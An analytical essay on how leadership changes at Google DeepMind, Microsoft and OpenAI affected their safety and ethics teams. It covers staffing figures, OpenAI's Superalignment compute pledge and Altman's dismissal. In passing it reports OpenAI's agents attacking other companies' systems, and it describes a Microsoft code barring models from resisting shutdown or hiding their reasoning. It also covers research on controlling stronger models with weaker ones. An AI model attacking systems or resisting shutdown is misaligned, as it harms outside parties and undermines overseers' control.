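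Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that when the change came, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and several senior researchers had left for rivals. Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times, described control moving from London to Silicon Valley and from a research culture to a business built on AI products.

Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division in early September. Some staff feared that being closer to the company's lobbyists would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. 0dev's *Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, raising safety independence concerns*, a weaker source, says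 that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources and that other safety teams would stay where they were.

This happened within weeks of Kavukcuoglu's promotion, but the timing doesn't show that the decision was his, because it is unclear when he took charge. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he already answered directly to Pichai as chief AI architect in June 2025. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had really been running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while". The new leadership could easily have begun a year before August 2026.

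Two AGI safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced in September 2026 that they were leaving. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*, both said AI was advancing faster than people's ability to make it safe, and neither complained of losing staff or computing time. Engels had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind. Their departures are therefore weak evidence that the new leadership had cut the team's resources.

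### Did Hassabis's new power make the difference?

On one reading, Hassabis, who worried about AI risk, gained control of Google's main AI unit, and the team working on catastrophic risk nearly doubled. He does seem to take the risk seriously, and when he stepped back in 2026 he wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right so that AGI goes well for humanity. Legg, a co-founder with the same long-standing interest in AGI, sponsored the team throughout its reported growth.

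The AGI safety team was under Hassabis both before and after the merger, which weakens this reading. He could have hired more safety researchers in 2022. His new position explains the growth only if the merger gave him money, posts or bargaining power he had lacked. That is plausible, since he gained Brain's researchers and Google wanted the new unit to succeed. But Pichai, who announced the merger and the later transfers, was above him throughout.

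The team's growth rate before 2023 would help show whether the merger contributed to the 39% growth that year. If the team had grown by 10% in 2022, the merger would be a plausible explanation for the jump to 39%. If it had already grown by 40%, the merger would have changed little. Monthly figures for 2023 would be more useful still, because Google announced the merger nearly four months into the year, and some of the growth may have come before then.

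Another explanation is that the AGI safety team grew only because the rest of the organization did. The most important figure for testing this is total headcount, which must cover the same groups at both dates. The totals below are invented, but the growth in AGI safety staff is roughly the reported 90%.

| | AGI safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind alone, start of 2023 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
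| DeepMind and Brain, start of 2023 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| Google DeepMind, August 2024 | 38 | 2,600 | 1.5% |

The team's share fell by a quarter measured against DeepMind alone, because the merger added a thousand colleagues, but rose by almost half measured against both units. The second comparison is the right one for judging whether Google gave this work a higher priority, although the starting figure should also include any Brain researchers already doing similar work and the model builders who arrived in April 2024. The first comparison is more relevant to how much weight the safety researchers carried among their immediate colleagues.

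Actual staff totals would show whether the team's share rose. It rose if the combined staff of all the groups that ended up in Google DeepMind grew by less than 90% between the start of 2023 and August 2024. For 2023 alone, the threshold is 39%. Growth that fast would be surprising in a year that began with mass layoffs at Alphabet, so the share probably rose, but Google may have spared its AI researchers or moved people over from other work. Even if the share rose, a researcher would need a comparison lab to link the rise to Hassabis.

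The rival reading also holds that ethics work lost independence, but that depends on what the ethics staff were supposed to be independent of. When Google moved them into DeepMind in 2024, they gained access to the people building the models but came under the same management. The 2026 move takes a responsibility team away from the developers and puts it near the company's lobbyists. Either move can count as a loss of independence, though the first can also count as a gain in influence. The dispute over Gebru and Mitchell had already damaged confidence in the ethics group while it was still under Dean, so the merger cannot be the whole explanation. It would be more useful to know how often ethics staff asked for product changes before and after each move, and how often they got them.

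## Microsoft: the 2023 ethics team layoffs and the new AI leadership of 2024

Google moved its ethics staff closer to its developers and later moved some of them away. Microsoft also had to decide how closely the two groups should work, and in March 2023 it laid off the last members of an ethics team that had worked between the people who wrote its rules and its product groups. Satya Nadella, who was chief executive throughout, hired DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman a year later to run a new AI division.

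### Who wrote the rules and who applied them

Microsoft uses the term "responsible AI" for keeping its systems in line with six principles, including fairness, privacy, and reliability and safety, so the term covers far more than catastrophic risk. Since 2019 a central Office of Responsible AI has coordinated this work and maintained the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. According to Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), the head of the office reported to the company's president, Brad Smith. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired a council that oversaw the programme.

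The Ethics and Society team, part of Microsoft's AI organisation, helped product groups apply the rules. Its members included engineers, designers and philosophers. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee recalled that people would read the office's principles and say they didn't know how these applied. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm a product might do.

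### The end of the Ethics and Society team

Platformer reported that the team was largest in 2020, at roughly 30 people. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Afterwards John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, told the team that pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high". When one employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same". Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting, which is better evidence than a former employee's memory, but it is still Montgomery's account of what his bosses wanted.

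Montgomery also said that the team was not going away and its work would move into the product teams. Most of its members transferred to other parts of Microsoft. Those who stayed said there were too few of them to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation, they learned on a call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of wider layoffs.

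In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) called the Ethics and Society team the company's central AI ethics team, which could suggest that no central group remained. But the Office of Responsible AI survived, and Microsoft told Platformer that it had been adding responsible-AI staff for six years. In May 2023 Microsoft said it had moved some Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams and then wound down the rest of the team, which affected seven people. It argued that a single team could not have met its objectives.

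The two accounts agree on the numbers. Most of the staff cut in October were transferred, which may have been only a change of label, and the last seven people were a real loss. The accounts disagree about whether the transferred staff kept doing the same work.

The team had limited authority even before the layoffs. In a 2022 memo, it warned that Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model, could produce images almost indistinguishable from a named artist's work. The memo's suggestions included blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few test countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

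Nadella had been chief executive since 2014, so a change at the top cannot explain the cut, but his priorities may. If Montgomery was right, Nadella, who had supported the creation of the responsible-AI council, now wanted OpenAI's models in products as fast as possible, and the ethics team lost out. Scott was also pushing for speed while he co-chaired the council. Had Microsoft appointed a new chief executive in early 2022, many people would probably have blamed that person for the cut.

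Microsoft is also a possible comparison for Google. It closed an ethics team without a change of leader, so the break-up of Google's Responsible Innovation team ten months later doesn't need a new leader to explain it either. But the two companies were competing directly, so neither is a clean comparison for the other. The race that followed ChatGPT may have hastened the end of Microsoft's team, but it cannot have started the team's decline, because the October 2022 reorganisation came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

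### Microsoft's counts of responsible-AI staff

Microsoft has published more about its staffing than most AI companies. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people who worked on responsible AI, either full time or as a core part of their job. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) said this group grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half now worked on it full time.

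| | May 2023 count | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| People working on responsible AI | nearly 350 | over 400 |
| Of whom full time | 129 | more than half |

The full-time staff grew from 129 to more than 200, or by at least 55%, much faster than the total, which rose 16.6% from 350, or by about 58 people. Even if all 58 worked full time, they would have brought the full-time group to only 187, so Microsoft probably also moved some part-timers to full-time work, as it had said in 2023 that it intended to do. Some of the growth in the total may come from relabelling existing employees, because Bloomberg Law reported that the additional members included them as well as new hires.

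These counts cannot show how closing the Ethics and Society team affected the total, because Microsoft published the first one almost two months after the layoffs. The seven people would have been only about 5% of the full-time staff, but the wider group of 350 included people in policy and sales, who could not necessarily do the work of the team's designers and engineers.

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) compared the new total with the size of the company's AI workforce. The advocacy group assumed that the 400 people amounted to 300 full-time posts and divided this by Glass.ai's estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. It called the result, about 4%, an upper limit because the workforce had presumably grown since. The estimate is rough, since a policy specialist might count as responsible-AI staff without being one of the 7,133. Counting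 only the 129 full-time staff of spring 2023 gives 1.8%, and neither figure shows how the share changed over time.

Staff growth was one of the key takeaways of the 2024 report, but not of the next two. The takeaways of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) concern tools, policies and compliance with new laws. The takeaways of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) include counts of reviews. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also handled more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that could cause serious injury or affect someone's access to healthcare. That is nearly a quarter of the 1,900 such cases it had received since 2019.

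An increase in reviews could reflect more reviewers, more products or shorter reviews. Microsoft had automated part of the process. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then selects the requirements the product must meet.

### Suleyman's arrival and his changing role

Nadella told staff on 19 March 2024 that Suleyman had joined Microsoft to lead its consumer AI work, including the Copilot assistant, according to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026). Suleyman would report directly to Nadella. Much of the staff of Inflection, the chatbot start-up Suleyman had co-founded and been running, also moved to Microsoft. Suleyman had founded DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit, and Microsoft hired him a year after laying off the last members of its own Ethics and Society team.

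Suleyman's public warnings include one about machines that seem conscious. The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push* reports that he has argued against designing AI to simulate emotions, desires or a sense of self. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has said Anthropic is open to the idea that its models may be conscious, and that Suleyman called such speculation very dangerous. Both men worry about losing control of AI, so ranking leaders by how worried they are would miss this disagreement.

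In November 2025 Microsoft announced a team under Suleyman to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In March 2026 he gave up direct responsibility for Copilot to concentrate on building advanced models, and the executives who took it over would report to Nadella. The Indian Express quoted part of a memo in which Nadella promised "the talent and compute" for models that would improve products, reduce costs and advance the state of the art. He did not mention safety in the quoted part, but a memo about who runs which product is weak evidence about a safety budget.

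The change had been in preparation for about nine months, according to Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026). If so, a baseline measurement of staffing would have to date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Exame also reports that a renegotiated contract with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence. The contract made Suleyman's new role possible, and it also gave Microsoft more reason to train its own advanced models. Microsoft would need people to test those models whoever was in charge. An increase in its safety staff after March 2026 could therefore result from the contract rather than from Suleyman's views.

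### Safety rules and tests since 2024

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, eleven months after Suleyman arrived. The framework sets out how to track and reduce capabilities in the company's most advanced models that could threaten national security or public safety. Microsoft acknowledged that it originated in voluntary commitments the company and fifteen other organisations made in May 2024 with the support of several governments, so Microsoft would probably have published something similar without Suleyman.

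Company-wide oversight also stayed outside Suleyman's division. Smith and Scott led the responsible-AI council in 2026, as they had in 2023. The division's MAI models appear as case studies in Microsoft's account of its review process. Microsoft also has agreements with American and British government institutes to help outside experts test its models. In early 2026 it revised the framework to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, but said the changes did not reflect shifts in operational policy.

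Suleyman is more likely to have influenced a new policy on sensitive interactions, which applies to conversational systems that remember users from one session to the next. It requires techniques to stop these systems behaving as if they were human, and limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Both are close to what Suleyman had been arguing for. But more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard that contains the policy, and they had other reasons to include it. People were increasingly asking chatbots for emotional support, and Microsoft described the risks for children in particular.

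Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft published in September 2026, is the clearest statement of how Suleyman's division wants its models to behave. Under the code, models must not resist correction or shutdown, or hide their reasoning from the people who review them. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it should fail the task. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reported that the code also bars models from claiming to be conscious, on the grounds that training them to imitate consciousness makes them harder to control. According to InfoCom, Microsoft accepts that it may have to give up some generality, autonomy or capability as a result.

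Microsoft is developing tests to go with the code. The tests start from 15 behaviours, such as transparency and support for human autonomy, and break each into smaller traits that evaluators can score. In one scenario, a user tells a model to stop a file transfer, and the model should stop without undoing the transfers already made unless asked. Microsoft generated the examples published with the code using one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1, so they may miss situations that the model would not produce. Microsoft also concedes that many of the behaviours can conflict and that there is no settled way to measure human wellbeing.

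When the code came out, it had not changed how Microsoft trained its models. The company opened a six-week consultation and planned to use a revised version for models from 2027 on. The timing also makes it hard to credit Suleyman alone. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* notes that the draft appeared days after Amodei called for a slowdown and a day after Nadella supported the idea. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked other companies' systems, and Microsoft cited such incidents as a reason to act. Suleyman called the release "a warning shot" and urged labs to coordinate on safety. The ban on imitating consciousness fits his earlier views well, but almost any lab might have written rules against resisting shutdown after that summer.

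None of these documents shows whether safety work gained or lost resources under Suleyman. Microsoft's counts of 350 and 400 people cover the whole company in 2023, before he arrived, so they cannot show how his division changed. Measuring that change would require a starting figure for the consumer AI teams he took over, with the people from Inflection counted separately so that their transfer does not look like growth.

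## OpenAI: the board crisis of November 2023 and the end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Six months later, OpenAI disbanded its best-known safety team. In spring 2026, the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company produced sworn testimony about why the board had dismissed Altman.

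### The Superalignment team and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. The usual ways of training a model to behave well rely on people judging what it does, and people could not reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team wanted to solve this problem within four years.

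The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of compute. Other AI systems would help check tasks that were too hard for people to check alone. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them. This work needed a lot of chips, so the promise of computing power mattered more to this team than it would have to most safety researchers.

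OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. In the subheading of the same announcement, it set a four-year deadline for solving the problem but gave no period for using the compute. The pledge covered work on the problem by any team. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could arguably have counted their compute towards the 20%.

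AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported Leike's statement that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new Superalignment team. Counting its members as new safety staff would overstate how much OpenAI's safety work grew that summer.

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman. According to Fortune (2024), they acted against the will of the chair, Greg Brockman, who immediately resigned. They said Altman had not been candid with them, and they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

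Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that over 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Many may have feared for the company's future, and they also stood to lose money because a sale of employees' shares was under way. On the Monday after the dismissal, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that Sutskever regretted his part in it and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. At the trial, he said he had signed a letter supporting Altman to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

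That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his October 2025 testimony that Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI and that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly denied having arranged the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the others had favoured a merger. The talks ended almost immediately. If they had succeeded, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might well have become OpenAI's new leader.

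Altman returned instead, and investors led by Microsoft pushed for changes to the board, as Fortune (2023) reported. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the court she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI safety and security, joined the board in August 2024, nine months after the crisis.

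### Was safety the reason?

Early reports linked Altman's dismissal to disagreements about risk. The day after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) described differences between Sutskever and Altman over how fast to commercialise AI products and how to limit harm to the public. According to Fortune (2024), Reuters reported that the dismissal might be connected to a secret project to build AI with better reasoning. Musk publicly wondered what had scared Sutskever so much. The sworn testimony, however, is mostly about whether the directors could trust Altman.

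Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo before the dismissal. He wrote on its first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. In his deposition, he said he had thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. Many of the memo's examples concern management. For instance, he wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

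One of the memo's examples does involve safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release, and Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the company's lawyer thought GPT-4 Turbo needed that review. Murati similarly testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

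Sutskever's evidence on this point is weaker than Murati's because he got it from her. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he said he had never spoken to the company's lawyer about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. Murati could testify directly to what Altman had told her. Her account would show that he misled her about a safety procedure, but not that the model was dangerous.

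Another incident was the release of GPT-4 in India before a safety review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman.

Toner and McCauley, who voted for the dismissal, are better witnesses to the board's reasons than executives who were not directors. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley listed his resistance to oversight, his lies and senior leaders' complaints to the board. She said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them. In these accounts, neither mentioned the Superalignment team's staff or compute.

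The directors' worries about honesty and safety are hard to separate, because a board that meets a few times a year learns from the chief executive whether the company has tested a model properly. If it can't believe him, it can't supervise safety. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

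Musk's lawyers asked an expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The principle is sensible, but it is unclear from Sutskever's answers whether the assumption is true.

Control of the board was also in dispute before Altman's dismissal. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and he testified that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at one point. That November, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

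Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said he had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several people left the board in quick succession for different reasons. The timing of the crisis therefore depended partly on departures that may have had nothing to do with safety. This makes it a little less likely that a sudden change in safety spending set off the dismissal.

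### Altman's account

Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about "misunderstandings". He also conceded that trust had broken down and that he and the directors had a "big difference of opinion", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little explanation beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming.

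Other witnesses supported parts of this account. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said it was never clear to him what Altman had failed to disclose. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. These statements help explain why so many employees took Altman's side, since the directors had asked people to accept a serious charge with very little evidence. Neither statement shows that the directors were wrong about him.

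Kolter testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, so he could speak only about what came later. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. This weakened Musk's claim to be the defender of safe AI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety work had shrunk.

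Most of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him. Sutskever and Murati now run rival AI companies. Sutskever also held a financial stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Harming the company could therefore have cost him money, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

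### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. It had deliberated for less than two hours. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its founders had unjustly enriched themselves. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

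The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its original nonprofit mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It also did not consider whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees.

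The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley said about Altman. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled why the board dismissed him, because Musk's claims were about money and the company's structure. The testimony is still valuable because the witnesses spoke under oath, and because OpenAI's lawyer showed how much of his memo Sutskever had not checked.

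### The safety teams after the crisis

Sutskever kept his title for six months after Altman came back, but Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that he never returned to work after the crisis. Some reports said he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. As with Aleksander Madry's later move away from the Preparedness team, the effect of losing Sutskever should be measured from when he stopped working with the team rather than when he left the company.

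OpenAI announced Sutskever's exit on 14 May 2024 and named Pachocki chief scientist (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned the same day. That Friday he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute over the past few months. Sutskever, by contrast, testified that he left because he had a big new vision that seemed better suited to a new company.

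OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic in August.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, estimated later that year that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, which means about 14 (47%) had left. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the departures were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

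Kokotajlo no longer worked at OpenAI when he gave the figure, though he still had friends there. Names reported in the press allow a rough check. Goldman lists eight people who left after Leike and Sutskever. Adding those two, Kokotajlo, and two researchers who had left earlier in the year, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, brings the total to 13. Some of them may not have belonged to Kokotajlo's group of 30, but the match suggests that his estimate was about right. Not all 13 resigned in protest. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information, and Kokotajlo said he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

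Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees at the time of the crisis to 1,700 almost a year later, according to Obsolete. The number of people working on AGI safety fell by almost half. If Kokotajlo's figures roughly fit those dates, their share of staff fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI would have needed about 66 AGI safety staff to keep the share constant.

These figures leave out people who worked on the safety of existing models. In May 2026 Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in teams that included Preparedness, model policy and investigations. Kolter counted many kinds of work that Kokotajlo had excluded, so the difference between his 200 and Kokotajlo's 16 does not show that safety work grew twelvefold.

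In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, the team's departing head, said its staff would be "distributed among other teams" (Fortune, 2024). Campbell, a member of the team, testified that she left after looking for another post at OpenAI and finding none where she could do the work she wanted. The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but reports from the time date it to May and are more likely to be right.

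### The refused requests for compute

Kahn spoke to six people who knew how the Superalignment team worked. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets for its teams every quarter, and the Superalignment team's share was far below that level. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for what the company called "flex" compute, but according to Kahn's sources, executives routinely rejected the team's requests.

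Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, but the sources said Murati and others helped make the decisions. Murati later became one of Altman's main critics in court. If the sources are right, she also helped keep compute from the safety team, so it is hard to describe the crisis as a contest between people who wanted to fund safety and people who didn't. She often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff, and both groups presumably wanted the same chips.

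In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Still, six people agreed, which is fairly strong evidence, particularly since Leike had complained about compute under his own name.

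### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. The table shows each reading as a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The last row shows one possible version of a late start.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Sum |
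|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% in each year | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Most of it in the last year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% | 20% |

The first reading would have given the team four times as much compute in total as either of the others. The team ended within its first year, after just over ten months. On the first reading, OpenAI clearly fell short. On the second, a team with 5% would have been exactly on schedule, though its members could truthfully have said that they never had anything close to 20%. Kahn's sources gave no figure for what the team received, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached 5%, or even 2%.

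"Secured" in OpenAI's pledge might mean only the chips it was already using, or also those it had ordered for later years, which could be a far larger number. OpenAI could also count work by other teams toward the four-year pledge, which runs until July 2027, so disbanding the Superalignment team did not by itself break it.

Still, people who read "20% of the compute" in July 2023 would hardly have expected 2%. Leike had said at the time that 20% of compute was "not a small amount". The refusals of flex compute also matter however the pledge is interpreted. An executive who wanted the team to succeed, and knew it had received far less than 20%, could have approved some of its requests even if the wording didn't oblige OpenAI to.

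### When the shortage began

If executives refused the team's requests before November 2023, the crisis cannot have caused those refusals. Kahn gives no dates for individual requests, but five of his six sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the crisis. The sixth disputed this and said the team had faced these problems from the beginning.

The shortage probably began before the board dismissed Altman. If the team's problems got worse in November, it must already have had some. All six also said that the team never came near 20%, which covers the four months between the announcement and the crisis. The sources mainly disagree about how much worse the shortage became afterwards.

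OpenAI's quarterly budgets could settle whether the board crisis affected the Superalignment team's resources. If they followed the calendar, executives set the budgets for the last two quarters of 2023 before the crisis and the budget for January to March 2024 after it. A sharp drop in the team's allocation in early 2024 would be good evidence that the crisis mattered, while a low but steady allocation would suggest that it mattered little. The record of flex requests would be even more useful, because it would show how much the team had asked for. Without that, a fall in the share of requests approved could simply mean that the researchers had started to ask for more.

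### Three explanations for the team's decline

Many former staff think the crisis weakened the people who argued for safety inside OpenAI. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough political capital to win arguments about compute, and he was gone after November. The directors who left had also been unusually concerned about AGI. Kokotajlo told Goldman that their removal "sort of sealed the deal", and that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been consolidating power since then, though he said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

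But the team did not get the 20% of compute it had been promised even between July and November 2023, when Sutskever was still chief scientist, a director and the team's co-leader, so his later absence can't explain the shortage. Kokotajlo also began worrying about the company's culture before the crisis and had already thought about leaving.

This favours the view that the underfunding came first. ChatGPT had become huge and needed chips to serve its users, and every research team wanted chips too. OpenAI had also made a generous promise without saying how it would keep it. So a team whose work might produce results in four years would probably have lost many arguments over compute, whoever sat on the board.

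Both explanations can be partly true. As an invented example, suppose the team needed 10% of OpenAI's compute and received 4% before the crisis and 2% after it. It would have been 8 percentage points short in early 2024. If its share would otherwise have stayed at 4%, the crisis could account for at most 2 of those points, and the other 6 would have been missing anyway. A shortage that existed before the crisis and grew after it fits what Kahn's sources said better than one that began in November.

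OpenAI's leaders described the change as a different approach to safety. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman emphasised rigorous testing and close links between safety and capabilities work. Kahn took this to mean that the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on future ones. The same month, OpenAI set up a committee to advise on safety decisions across the company. On this view, OpenAI mostly relabelled the team's work and spread it across other groups.

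Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's critics, provided some evidence for this. He told Goldman that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI had also expected from the start that many teams would contribute to superalignment.

However, relabelling can't explain why some people left the company altogether, or why Campbell didn't find a suitable post. It also can't explain why executives refused the requests, since the team still existed at the time. If testing the next product replaced research on controlling superintelligence, OpenAI may have kept the same number of safety staff while giving up much of what the Superalignment team was set up to do.

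The evidence suggests that the cause lay mainly within OpenAI rather than in a general loss of interest in AGI safety among the labs. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by 37% in the first eight months of 2024, while OpenAI was losing nearly half of its AGI safety researchers. The comparison isn't clean, since some of the people who left OpenAI joined rivals. Most likely, OpenAI gave the Superalignment team too little compute from the start, and the board crisis then removed the person best placed to get it more.

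## OpenAI: executive exits and safety reorganisations from September 2024 to 2026

Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive after the Superalignment team ended, but many of the executives and safety leaders below him left or changed jobs over the next two years. OpenAI also closed or reorganised several safety teams.

| Leader | Exit or change of job | Nearest team change |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph | Announced their exits on 25 September 2024 | Altman named the head of a new Mission Alignment team that day |
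| Miles Brundage | Announced his exit in October 2024 | AGI Readiness closed at the same time |
| Lilian Weng | Left in November 2024 | None; Johannes Heidecke took over her role |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Gave up the top Preparedness job in spring 2025 | Several teams shared the Preparedness work |
| Joshua Achiam | Became chief futurist in early 2026 and announced his exit in July | Mission Alignment closed when he changed jobs |
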